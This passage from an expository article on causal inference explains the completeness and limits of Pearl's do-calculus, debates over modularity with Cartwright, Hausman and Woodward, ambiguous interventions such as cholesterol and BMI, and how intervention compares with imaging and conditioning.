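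This completes the proof, because if an effect is identifiable, no hedge exists for it, so the algorithm succeeds and its steps can be translated into the three rules. Tian and Pearl had already found a test that can be done by eye for the effect of a single variable X on all the others together. This effect is identifiable unless a chain of hidden common causes connects X to a variable that X directly affects.

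The 2006 papers stated the hedge criterion slightly wrongly, saying that the effect of a joint action is identifiable only if there is no hedge for any part of the action. Shpitser retracted this in 2023, after Ema Perkovic showed him a counterexample in which a joint effect is identifiable although the effect of one of the two actions is not. Pearl's 1994 graph is also a counterexample, because it has a hedge for do(x) but the effect of do(x) and do(y2) together is identifiable. In the corrected version, identifiability depends on whether there is a hedge for the action as a whole. The mistake did not affect the algorithm or the proof that it is complete.

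Pearl's conjecture about joint actions follows from the corrected criterion. If the effect of a joint action is not identifiable, it has a hedge whose outer set contains at least one of the variables acted on, say X1. The same two sets also form a hedge for do(x1) alone, because acting on fewer variables cuts fewer routes to the outcome. So the effect of at least one of the single actions is not identifiable either.

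### Conditional effects and data from experiments

An observation can make an effect identifiable or stop it from being so. Suppose a drug affects recovery only by changing blood pressure, and a hidden trait influences both who takes the drug and their blood pressure:

drug → blood pressure → recovery

The effect of the drug on recovery is not identifiable, because of the hidden common cause. But for patients whose blood pressure after taking the drug is known, the drug gives no further information about recovery, so

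P(recovery | do(drug), blood pressure) = P(recovery | blood pressure).

The earlier hospital check-up example is the opposite case, where the effect stops being identifiable if we look only at people who came for the check-up.

Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are also complete for conditional effects. Their method first uses Rule 2 to turn as many observations as possible into actions. They showed that there is always a single largest set of observations for which this works, so the order of conversion doesn't matter. If some observations w remain, the method finds the joint probability of y and w under the actions and divides it by the probability of w. The difficult part of the proof was ruling out cases where this ratio is identifiable but the joint probability is not. They proved that no such cases occur once Rule 2 can convert no more observations. An earlier algorithm by Tian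 lacked this guarantee, and Shpitser and Pearl found a graph in which it accepted an effect that is not identifiable.

Experiments can supply what observations lack. In the drug example, a short trial could assign the drug at random and measure only blood pressure. Combining its results with the hospital's records gives

P(recovery | do(drug)) = the sum over blood pressures of P(recovery | blood pressure) × P(blood pressure | do(drug)).

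In *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019) studied which effects one can identify from a collection of experiments on other variables. The rules are complete for this problem too, provided every observed variable is either recorded or set in each data source. The short trial meets this condition even though it doesn't record recovery. Recovery comes after blood pressure, so by Rule 3 setting recovery would not have changed the trial's results.

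### An identifiable probability that the rules can't derive

Separate studies often record different variables. In November 2026, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, proved that the rules are not complete for data of this kind. Their counterexample involves no actions at all. Its graph is

W ← X ← U → Z → T,

where U is hidden. Suppose one survey records X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. The problem is to find P(w, t), although no survey recorded W and T together.

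The three surveys do determine the answer. W depends on the other variables only through X, and T only through Z, so

P(z, w) = the sum over x of P(x, z) × P(w | x)

P(x, t) = the sum over z of P(x, z) × P(t | z)

P(w, t) = the sum over x of P(x, t) × P(w | x).

The surveys provide everything in the first equation except P(w | x). There is one such equation for each value of z, and one can try to solve them for the unknown values of P(w | x). They may have many solutions, but all of them lead to the same P(w, t). To see this, substitute the second equation into the third and then use the first:

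P(w, t) = the sum over z of P(t | z) × P(z, w).

P(w | x) no longer appears, so the choice of solution doesn't matter. Kivva and colleagues also prove that the surveys do not identify P(w | x), P(t | z) or the joint distribution of all four variables. The surveys therefore determine P(w, t) but not the probabilities normally used to calculate it.

To show that the rules can't produce this answer, they use a family of models in which each observed variable is either 1 or −1. Three numbers, a, b and c, specify the strength of the connections:

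P(x, z) = (1 + c × x × z) / 4

P(w | x) = (1 + a × x × w) / 2

P(t | z) = (1 + b × z × t) / 2

Here a and b lie between −1 and 1, and c between −1/4 and 1/4. If c is positive, for example, X and Z tend to have the same sign, and if c is 0 they are independent. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the variables that are not needed gives

P(x, t) = (1 + cb × x × t) / 4

P(z, w) = (1 + ca × z × w) / 4

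P(w, t) = (1 + cab × w × t) / 4.

The surveys give c, cb and ca, and the problem is to find cab. If c is not 0, then cab = (ca × cb) / c. For example, if c = 0.2 and a = b = 0.5, then ca and cb are both 0.1, so cab = 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 and P(W = 1, T = 1) = 1.05 / 4 = 0.2625. If c is 0, W and T are independent and P(W = 1, T = 1) = 0.25, but the formula gives 0 / 0.

Perhaps some cleverer formula covers both cases. Kivva and colleagues prove that none does, if it may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Write m for ca and n for cb. Any such formula for P(W = 1, T = 1) can be put in the form N / D, where N and D are polynomials in c, m and n. Since 4 × P(W = 1, T = 1) − 1 equals mn / c when c is not 0,

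m × n × D = c × (4N − D).

This holds whenever c is between 0 and 1/4 and m and n are both between −c and c. Two polynomials that are equal throughout such a region are equal everywhere, so the equation also holds at c = 0, where the right-hand side is 0. D must then be 0 for all m and n when c = 0. But the models with c = 0 are valid, and the formula fails to give their answer of 0.25 because it divides by zero.

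No derivation with Pearl's rules exists, because it would give a formula of the kind that the theorem excludes. The rules replace one probability with another, and the ordinary laws of probability use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The derivation would depend on the graph and on which surveys exist, not on the numbers in them, so the same formula would have to work in every model. The formula would also be defined at c = 0, because the rules divide only by probabilities, which are all positive by assumption.

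The formula (ca × cb) / c is correct except when c = 0, which may be an unlikely coincidence, but excluding that case would not let the rules derive it. A derivation that worked for other values of c would also work for c = 0, and none does. Reaching the formula requires solving simultaneous equations, whereas the rules only rewrite expressions. A computer can easily solve them, so the theorem shows a limit of the rules, not of what anyone can learn from the surveys. In practice, sampling error is a bigger worry when c is small. If c is 0.01 and each survey covers 10,000 people, the typical error in c is as large as c itself.

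The completeness theorems of 2006 remain valid because they assume that the data cover all the observed variables together. If a single survey had recorded X, Z, W and T, one could find P(w, t) by summing over X and Z. Kivva and colleagues point out that earlier authors had established completeness only through particular algorithms and had not defined it in general. They call the rules complete for a type of problem if the rules and ordinary probability theory can express every identifiable effect in terms of the available probabilities alone. They prove that the rules meet this definition for full observational data, for the collections of experiments described above, and for conditional effects.

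In 1994, however, Pearl called the rules "possibly complete" for a broader task, which was to predict the effects of actions from an "unstructured collection of probabilistic statements, some observational and some causal". Three surveys of different pairs of variables are such a collection, and the rules are not complete for the task as he first described it.

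## Actions that change more than one mechanism

Every result so far depends on the premise that an action can replace the mechanism of one variable without changing the others. Philosophers call this premise *modularity*, and economists often call it *autonomy*. Pearl adopted it as a convention in 1994. In a graph with a regime variable F, it means that the only arrow out of F goes to X.

The convention is part of the definition of do(x), but whether a particular real-world act is a do(x) is an empirical question. Suppose the hospital from the severity example orders treatment for everybody and pays for it by cutting nursing care, which lowers every patient's probability of recovery by 0.05. The post-intervention formula gives a recovery rate of 0.70 under do(treatment), but the hospital gets 0.65, no better than under the doctors' usual practice. The figure of 0.70 is still correct for an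 action that changes treatment and affects everything else only through treatment, but the hospital's order also changed nursing care directly.

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the statistician Dawid (2020) builds this question into his account of causation based on regime variables. Researchers may apply a probability from one regime to another only if they can argue that it is the same in both, and he thinks they have to make that argument anew in each context.

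### Toasters, sealed devices and carburettors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many systems cannot be altered one mechanism at a time. Her main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it closes a circuit, an electromagnet pulls a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever then pushes the rack out and breaks the circuit. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, nothing in a working toaster can move the rack without moving the lever. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. Cartwright thinks that calling the bolt a separate cause of the rack's movement confuses the causes inside the toaster with the design that makes them work.

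She also imagines a sealed device whose parts work only in a vacuum, so nobody can reach one part without stopping them all. If causation required a way to alter each step separately, we would have to accept one of two unattractive conclusions, either that nobody could build such a device or that the steps inside it would not cause one another.

Cartwright distinguishes two meanings of modularity. The first is that each effect in a system has a cause of its own that can move it through its whole range, and these examples count against only that meaning. The second, which Pearl assumes, is that there could be another system with the same laws except for one, which instead holds its variable at a fixed value. Cartwright sees no grounds for assuming that such a system is always possible, but she doesn't pursue the point in this paper.

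The toaster meets Pearl's requirement. Someone could remove the bolts and clamp the rack, and the lever would still break the circuit. Holding the rack of an intact toaster would not work, because that would hold the lever too. An engineer could build a second copy of the sealed device and jam one part before closing the lid.

Cartwright's 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* criticizes Pearl's version using the example of a carburettor. The shape of its chamber appears in several of the equations for the flow of fuel and air, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one equation changes the others as well. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers that one can override an equation without changing its parameters. Nobody can change the gravitational acceleration g for only one of two falling objects, but somebody can catch one while the other keeps falling.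 Similarly, a flow regulator could fix the flow of fuel from one tube without changing the chamber. This seems right, provided that the regulator doesn't disturb the air around it, which someone would have to check.

Pearl's second defence is that deleting an equation is an operation on symbols and needs no physical counterpart. A government can ban cigarette advertising but cannot simply stop people smoking. Researchers can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and can sometimes work it out from experiments on advertising. Pearl grants that whether such quantities correspond to changes anyone can make is "a totally different question", which concedes much of Cartwright's practical complaint. People who evaluate a policy want to know what will happen when it is implemented, and she thinks they can usually be sure that the policy will not be a precise change to one variable.

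### Hausman and Woodward's defence

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward hold that modularity belongs to the idea of causation itself. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), Woodward defines the parts of a mechanism as things whose behaviour one could in principle change independently. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, go further. They argue that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects must also accept the Markov condition. In outline, the argument concerns two variables X and Y, neither of which causes the other:

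1. If somebody changes X from outside, Y stays as it was.
2. Among cases with the same values of the common causes of X and Y, any remaining variation in X comes from influences on X alone.
3. Such variation is as good as a change from outside.
4. Therefore X and Y are independent given their common causes.

Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a chemical factory. Whenever the factory runs a certain process, it yields both a chemical and a pollutant with probability 0.8, and neither with probability 0.2. If the two were independent given that the process has run, they would appear together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 rather than 0.8.

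Premise 1 is true of the factory, because draining the chemical from its tank leaves the pollutant where it is. Premise 2 is false of it, because a single chance event determines whether both products appear. Manipulability alone therefore doesn't imply the Markov condition. The argument also needs something like Pearl's assumption that each variable has its own independent disturbance.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, reply that people who think of causes as means of controlling their effects also expect correlations not to arise spontaneously. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they admit gaps in their first argument and rebuild it, but they continue to doubt Cartwright's counterexamples. Their doubt is reasonable for an actual factory, because something must happen in the vat on the successful runs that doesn't happen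 on the others, and adding that event to the graph restores the Markov condition. If the process were irreducibly chancy and produced both substances in one step, there would be no such event to add.

Woodward also appeals to experiments. He thinks they are informative because causal claims are about what happens when somebody manipulates the cause. Cartwright replies that researchers often manage without a way to manipulate the cause that doesn't also change something else that affects the outcome. For example, giving patients a drug also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers give a control group a dummy pill rather than look for another way to get the drug into the body. If the drug raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points compared with no pill, and the dummy raises it by 5, the drug's own contribution is 10 points, assuming that the two effects add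 together.

But in a trial where nobody knows who got which pill, the coin that assigns the pills affects recovery only through the drug. The researchers in her example have therefore built the kind of separate cause that she says they do without. Building it took ingenuity, and Hausman and Woodward's argument doesn't guarantee that one can be built for every system.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

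Some acts are ambiguous even when nothing interferes with them. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give the example of researchers who discover that cholesterol is linked to heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the paper's invented figures, total cholesterol is high if both kinds are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. In the example, HDL also causes another illness, Disease 1.

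Consider a patient in whom both kinds are high, and two drugs that each bring total cholesterol down to medium:

| Drug | HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease | Risk of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lowers LDL | high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowers HDL | low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The probability of heart disease given do(total cholesterol = medium) is therefore 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the drug. In the population, HDL is high in 20 percent of people and LDL, independently, in 40 percent. Among people observed to have a medium total, those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by 32 to 12, so the overall risk in this group is (32 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.1) / 44, or about 0.61. Setting the total to medium would give the same risk only if the drugs happened to produce the same mixture of high-LDL and high-HDL cases.

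No action can change total cholesterol while leaving both HDL and LDL unchanged, because the total is defined by its parts. There is therefore no mechanism to override, and modularity fails as a matter of logic. Applying the post-intervention formula mechanically, with total cholesterol drawn as an ordinary effect (HDL → total ← LDL), gives yet another answer. Setting the total cuts both arrows and leaves HDL, LDL and the risk of heart disease unchanged, so the result is 0.48, the risk in the whole population.

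Researchers who ran a randomised trial of only the first drug would find a risk of 0.1, and their results wouldn't suggest that another way of reaching the same total could be disastrous. Spirtes and Scheines think the honest answers are to report the whole range of effects or to say "can't tell", unless someone can assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the act.

Ambiguity can also mislead researchers who infer causal graphs from data. Suppose they measure total cholesterol, Disease 1 and Disease 2, which LDL causes, but don't measure HDL or LDL. The diseases are independent of each other, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. Standard methods therefore treat total cholesterol as a collider and conclude that changing it would affect neither disease. But the drug that lowers HDL cuts the risk of Disease 1 from 0.9 to 0.2.

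### When a coarse variable is good enough

In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines make the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol. The risk is 0.1 if the total is low, 0.3 if it is medium and 0.8 if it is high. Both drugs now reduce our patient's risk from 0.8 to 0.3, so the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is unambiguous. Its effect on Disease 1 is still ambiguous, which shows that a coarse variable can be a good summary for one outcome but not for another.

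In general, let v be a full setting of the fine variables and c the coarse value it adds up to. The effect of do(c) on Y has a single value if P(y | do(v)) is the same for every v that gives c. A coarse model faithfully summarises a fine one if this holds for every action and outcome in the coarse model. Changing the fine model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as changing the coarse model directly.

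A weaker condition may be enough in practice. If every drug on the market lowered LDL and left HDL alone, doctors could safely use total cholesterol to predict a drug's effect on patients like ours. The predictions would fail once a drug that changed HDL came on the market.

In the second version, heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL once the total is known. The arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease don't imply this independence, which holds only because the two kinds of medium total happen to have equal risks. The usual assumption of faithfulness excludes such equalities, so it rules out in advance that total cholesterol could be a safe summary. Spirtes and Scheines therefore relax the assumption to allow for them.

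### The effect of obesity

Epidemiologists have long had a dispute of this kind about body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Many studies compare death rates at different BMIs and report an effect of obesity on mortality. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman object that these studies do not specify how anyone's BMI would change, and that different methods could lead to different death rates at the same BMI. Exercise and liposuction, for example, might differ in this way. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes their conclusion that the outcome a person would have had "when assigned to a BMI of 20 is too vague a concept".

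They describe this as a failure of *consistency*, the assumption that people who had a certain exposure fared as they would have if somebody had assigned it to them. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) set a related condition for analysing records as if they came from a randomised experiment. The treatments compared must be well-defined interventions that match the versions of treatment in the data. A standard pill can meet this condition, but a BMI of 20 that results from running in one person and illness in another does not. On his website, Hernán still gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that is often taken for granted but isn't a good scientific one.

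*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, by the same reasoning, high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes would not count as causes, and epidemiologists could study only interventions.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) stands for a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves intact every process that responds to it. It was never meant to depend on how obesity is changed. Diet and exercise have effects of their own, but those are part of do(diet) and do(exercise), which are different quantities. He compares obesity with tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of air in the tyre, yet drivers can sensibly discuss how pressure affects the ride.

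Pearl also thinks the neutral quantity is useful. If obesity itself harmed nobody, a drug whose only proven benefit was to reduce it would not be worth buying. A biological effect may also stay the same from one country to another, while the effect of a campaign against obesity depends on how people respond to it.

This exchange mixes up two problems. The first, which Pearl's reply deals with, is that the means of losing weight may have side effects, as when exercise strengthens the heart whether or not the person loses weight. The second is that people with the same BMI can have very different bodies. Losing ten kilograms of fat lowers a person's BMI as much as losing ten kilograms of muscle, and even a change with no side effects has to remove fat, muscle or some other tissue. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors.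 But his defence then relies on factors that the studies mostly did not measure, since they measured BMI.

The comparison with gas works because the tyre responds to a given pressure in roughly the same way whatever combination of volume, temperature and amount of air produces it. Pressure is like total cholesterol in the second version of the example. Whether BMI is like that for mortality is an empirical question that neither side can settle by definition. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a rule that fits this point, under which X is a suitable cause to study only if interventions on it are well defined *with respect to Y*.

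### Repairing the model

When people know what else an action changes, they can include those changes in the model. The hospital's order changes both treatment and nursing care. Pearl's 1994 model has a regime variable for each, and setting both gives the correct recovery rate of 0.65.

If the side effects follow from the act by themselves, it is better to add them as variables. A programme of exercise might have the graph

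exercise → weight → mortality

exercise → fitness → mortality.

Starting the programme is then an ordinary do(exercise), and the arrows in the graph represent how exercise improves fitness. The graph shows why a trial of exercise doesn't by itself measure the effect of weight. With further assumptions, the rules can sometimes separate the two, and Pearl notes that under certain conditions one can infer the effect of obesity from experiments on diet.

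The remedy for an ambiguous variable is to replace it with finer ones, such as HDL and LDL. If the finer variables are known but the act could still be carried out in several ways, the act amounts to "do this or that". The model then gives a range of effects, unless someone adds an assumption about which way is more likely.

None of these repairs helps with a side effect that nobody has thought of. Pearl is right that his calculus can handle complicated policies only if the model describes the changes they make, and Cartwright worries largely about changes it leaves out. Researchers can sometimes notice the problem when experiments conflict, as trials of different diets would in the cholesterol example. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that such hidden ambiguity may be one reason why experiments in medicine and psychology fail to replicate.

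Agreement between experiments, by contrast, is evidence that a change they share produced the result. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to assign people at random to several programmes that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If health improved by similar amounts in all of them, weight loss would be the natural explanation. However, this test depends on the programmes having little else in common. If all of them also led people to eat more vegetables, the vegetables could be responsible.

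## Intervening compared with imaging and with conditioning

In 1976 David Lewis described imaging, an alternative to conditioning as a way to suppose that something is true. Imaging starts from a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be, with a probability for each. To suppose that A is true, one excludes every world where A is false and moves its probability to the remaining worlds most like it. Conditioning excludes the same worlds but distributes their total probability among all the remaining worlds, in proportion to the probability each already had.

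Imaging on a low barometer reading moves the probability of a day with normal pressure and a normal reading to worlds where the pressure is still normal and only the reading differs. Conditioning on a low reading gives 89 percent of that probability to worlds with low pressure, because most low readings occur when the pressure is low.

In 1994 Pearl thought imaging suited actions better than conditioning did, but complained that imaging left the choice of nearest worlds "almost unconstrained". He later worked out which choice gives the same results as do(x).

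### When do(x) is a case of imaging

Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017) divides the variables into X, which the action sets, Y, the descendants of X, and Z, everything else. He calls Z the past, although it may include later events that X does not affect. The proof needs two conditions:

- The worlds nearest to an excluded world are all those with X = x and the same past.
- These worlds share its probability in proportion to their own prior probabilities.

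Consider a surviving world with the values x, y and z. The excluded worlds with the same past have a total probability of P(z) × (1 − P(x | z)), and our world receives the fraction P(y | x, z) of it. It also keeps its original probability, P(y | x, z) × P(x | z) × P(z). The sum is

P(y | x, z) × P(z) = P(x, y, z) / P(x | z).

This is the post-intervention formula, which divides by the probability of x given its parents. P(x | z) equals that probability because, once the parents are known, the rest of the past gives no further information about X.

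In the treatment example, untreated patients have a total probability of 0.5, made up of 0.1 for severe cases and 0.4 for mild ones. Supposing that everybody gets the treatment moves the 0.1 to treated severe patients and the 0.4 to treated mild patients:

| Treated patients | Prior probability | Received by imaging | After imaging | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, recovered | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
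| Severe, not recovered | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Mild, recovered | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Mild, not recovered | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The probability of recovery is 0.70 after imaging, as under do(treatment), and 0.58 after conditioning.

The result depends heavily on the first condition. Suppose we measured nearness by counting matching facts, including whether the patient recovered. For an untreated patient who recovered, the nearest world with treatment would then be one where an equally ill patient got the treatment and recovered. All patients would keep the outcome they had, and the recovery rate would stay at 0.65, as if the treatment did nothing. The delta rule makes this mistake, which Pearl avoids by measuring distance as the number of mechanisms one must override. Giving a patient the treatment while keeping the past the same takes one override, and a different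 past would take more.

The second condition is needed only because these worlds leave out the random disturbances. Huber includes them in *Intervening is Conditioning*. Each excluded world then has a single nearest world, the one the remaining equations produce from the same disturbances, so there are no ties to break. Among the untreated severe patients, those who recovered (0.04) would also recover with treatment, and so would a few of the others (0.01), again giving 0.05.

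### "Do this or that"

Imaging applies to any supposition, including "X is x1 or x2", but Pearl's model doesn't define do(x1 or x2), because an intervention replaces the equation for X with one that gives it a definite value, and "x1 or x2" doesn't specify one. Yet people often receive such instructions, as in Pearl's examples "exercise at least 30 minutes daily" and "paint the wall either green or purple". Predicting the result requires specifying how often each option would occur in each kind of case, which the existing probabilities may not determine.

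One could use imaging to fill the gap, and Pearl tests this idea on a town with three restaurants. Without instructions, taxi drivers take 80 percent of visitors to the first restaurant and 10 percent to each of the others. After a terrible meal at the first, a visitor says they should have asked the driver for either of the other two. The question is where the driver would then have taken them.

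If the model does not include the drivers, all worlds have the same past, and imaging gives the same answer as conditioning, 0.5 for each of the remaining restaurants. But suppose there are two types of driver. One in ten is on the payroll of the third restaurant and takes everyone there. The others take eight-ninths of their passengers to the first restaurant and one-ninth to the second. These habits produce the same overall shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent. If visitors rule out the first restaurant, the drivers on the payroll still go to the third and the others go to the second. Imaging within each type therefore gives 0.9 for the second restaurant and 0.1 for the third.

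Ignoring the drivers' types can even reverse the order of the two restaurants. If one driver in five were on the payroll, imaging without regard to type would give the second restaurant a probability of 0.31 and the third 0.69, while imaging within types would give 0.8 and 0.2. The definite request "take us to the second restaurant" avoids this problem because the chance of a good meal there is the same whoever drives, as long as the food depends only on the restaurant.

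Pearl shows that imaging on "x2 or x3" is equivalent to a stochastic policy in which the agent observes the past z and then chooses x2 or x3 with probabilities proportional to P(x2 | z) and P(x3 | z). People who say "either of the other two" may not have this policy in mind.

Pearl ends with an imaginary debate. The imaging theorist argues that anyone who believes the story about the drivers should accept 0.9, and that without a reason to believe it, 0.5 is the best available estimate. The structural theorist replies that the data don't show how drivers would behave with fewer options. On this view, the probability of an outcome y lies between P(y | do(x2)) and P(y | do(x3)), and a more precise answer requires a model of the drivers. Pearl concludes that the limits of structural models are "there for a reason", because they alert decision makers to ambiguous instructions. He also reports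 the philosopher James Joyce's remark that defenders of imaging need not accept the answer it gives here, because determining which worlds are nearest may take a great deal of information.

The structural theorist's range is correct in the restaurant example but can be too narrow elsewhere. Suppose drug A cures half of all patients and drug B cures the other half. Giving everyone the same drug cures 50 percent, but a doctor told to "give A or B" could cure everybody by matching drugs to patients, or nobody by mismatching them.

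Some philosophers would rather extend causal models to cover disjunctions. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, consider a captain who may order two soldiers to shoot a prisoner, and ask whether the prisoner would have lived if at least one soldier had held fire. An intervention could stop the first soldier, the second, or both. R. A. Briggs proposed in 2012 that such a counterfactual is true only if it holds under all three interventions. If each soldier's shot is sure to kill, the counterfactual is false on this proposal, because stopping only one soldier would not have saved the prisoner.

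Rosella and Sprenger extend this approach to probabilities. In their example, the captain gives the order with probability 0.5. Each soldier fires with probability 0.9 after an order and 0.1 without one. The prisoner dies with probability 0.9 if both fire, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Learning that the prisoner died raises the probability of the order to 0.82. Given the death, the prisoner would have survived with probability 0.598 if somebody had stopped one particular soldier from firing, and 0.9 if somebody had stopped both.

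They take a weighted average of the three results, weighting each intervention in inverse proportion to the number of original causal dependences it breaks. Stopping one soldier breaks only that soldier's dependence on the captain. Stopping both breaks three dependences, because the two soldiers and the prisoner's fate no longer depend on the captain. The weights are therefore 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the average is about 0.64.

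Imaging gives about 0.56 if the nearest worlds are those where just one soldier holds fire. Rosella and Sprenger call this paradoxical because it is lower than any of the three interventions gives. It is lower because sometimes only the first soldier would have fired. Stopping that soldier then means that nobody fires, whereas imaging changes nothing, since another soldier has already held fire, and the first soldier still shoots.

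The lower figure makes sense as the result of a policy. Someone who intervenes only when both soldiers are about to fire prevents fewer shots than someone who always stops the first soldier. The two methods therefore seem to correspond to different policies that the sentence could describe, the kind of ambiguity Pearl warned about.

### Conditioning on more evidence

Other writers argue that intervening is a form of conditioning, but on more evidence. Pearl's regime variable, F, already makes this possible. In his 1994 paper, Pearl calls conditioning "clearly inadequate" for actions, and then analyses interventions "by Bayesian conditionalization". These remarks are consistent because the first is about the distribution over the original variables and the second is about a larger distribution that includes F. Hospital records alone don't provide the larger distribution, so someone has to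 construct it by assuming that F acts directly only on X and has no common cause with the other variables.

Huber expresses the idea using Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, according to which people should condition on everything they have learned. Someone who learns that X = x "has been made true" has learned more than that X = x. In the barometer example, the probability of a storm is 0.72 given a low reading, but 0.31 given that somebody pushed the needle down.

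This is persuasive, but conditioning gives 0.31 only if pushing the needle is independent of the weather. Suppose a nervous sailor pushes it down on 40 percent of days with low pressure and 10 percent of other days. Learning that the sailor pushed the needle then raises the probability of a storm to 0.54, while P(storm | do(reading low)) remains 0.31. To get 0.31 by conditioning, the evidence must include the fact that somebody moved the needle for reasons unconnected with the weather. That is a causal assumption, and Huber's phrase "hard intervention" must be read as including it.

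Huber makes a stronger claim as well, that one can predict the effects of interventions without specifying a causal model. Call a variable *exogenous* if nothing in the model causes it, as with the random disturbances, and let u be a full set of values for the exogenous variables. Huber's formula for the probability of y after the intervention is

the sum over u of P(y | x, u) × P(u).

It uses no graph, only a division of the variables into exogenous ones and the rest. But in these models u determines the natural value of X. If that value is x, the intervention changes nothing. Otherwise, x and u never occur together, so P(x and u) is zero and the usual definition gives P(y | x, u) no value. In the treatment example, a patient with eX = 0.9 never gets the treatment under usual practice, however ill they are, so no records could show how treatment affects such patients. Huber notes a similar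 problem with zero probabilities and says that one can always consult the causal model. But then one needs the model whenever the intervention changes anything.

Huber also uses the thesis to argue that one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory.

### Defining causes through decisions

Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), object that Pearl's approach requires causal knowledge from the start. Suppose we want to know whether wealth makes a person happy, and we can give them a large sum of money that they know somebody stole. The gift is an intervention on wealth alone if they don't care where the money came from, but not if knowing it was stolen makes them miserable. We must therefore know whether the gift affects happiness directly before we can call it an atomic intervention.

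To avoid this, they start from Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which an act and the state of the world together determine what happens. In one of their examples, a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, and the patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover. A state of the world specifies what would happen under each recommendation. In one such state, the patient follows the doctor's advice either way and recovers only with the treatment.

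There are 16 conceivable states. The doctor rules out the four in which the recommendation affects whether the patient recovers but not whether they take the treatment. In the other twelve, if both recommendations lead to the same choice about treatment, they also lead to the same result. This makes taking the treatment a cause of recovery *with respect to* the doctor's decision.

The definition is clear and doesn't use the word "cause". But nobody can observe which state a patient is in, because the doctor makes only one recommendation. Ruling out the four states requires judging what would have happened under the other recommendation, and a distribution over recommendations, treatments and recoveries doesn't contain that information. Heckerman and Shachter have therefore replaced one kind of causal judgement with another, which may be easier for a decision maker to think about.

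### Dawid's regimes and Pearl's reply

Dawid also starts from a decision in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, where he imagines having a headache and wondering whether to take aspirin. He needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if he takes the aspirin and one if he doesn't, and he picks the act whose distribution he prefers. He doesn't need a probability for his own choice. He also doesn't need to know how the two durations are related for a single headache, which no data could reveal because he can't both take the aspirin and not take it.

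These distributions are hard to get from records of people who chose their own treatment. Dawid uses a regime indicator F like Pearl's. The simplest helpful assumption is that the outcome Y is independent of F given the treatment T. Patients with the same treatment then have the same distribution of outcomes in every regime, so he can use the records directly. If there are confounders, he needs weaker assumptions of the same kind.

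Unlike an ordinary variable, Dawid's F has no probabilities, so P(y | F = do(x)) is not a ratio of two probabilities, as a conditional probability normally is. It belongs to a family of distributions, one for each regime, and Dawid extended the algebra of conditional independence to cover such families. Intervening is therefore written like conditioning but means choosing a distribution from the family. Pearl had complained that the decision theorists' P_A and P_B were just labels with nothing to connect them, and Dawid's independence assumptions provide that connection.

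Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replied that these assumptions must come from a causal graph. Dawid illustrates the point with two graphs:

F → treatment → recovery

F → treatment ← recovery

Without F, the two graphs fit the same data. With F, the first implies that recovery is independent of the regime once the treatment is known, and the second implies that changing the regime has no effect on recovery. Anyone adding F must therefore already know which way the arrow between treatment and recovery points. Pearl says he soon stopped drawing F for this reason, since the extra variable only clutters a graph that already shows the arrow's direction.

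Pearl also doubts that people store causal knowledge as lists of independences. After working with Dawid's notation for 37 years, he still can't tell by looking at such a list whether he has left something out, but he finds a graph easy to check. He adds that Dawid's approach excludes questions about what would have happened to a particular individual.

Dawid answered that he starts with a graph that contains F and already expresses his causal assumptions, and never adds F to a graph that shows only correlations. Pearl leaves the regime variables out and expects readers to assume they are there. Drawing them makes people examine the causal assumptions, and one can leave them out for variables on which no intervention makes sense. Dawid also thinks Pearl's equations give ambiguous answers to questions about individuals.

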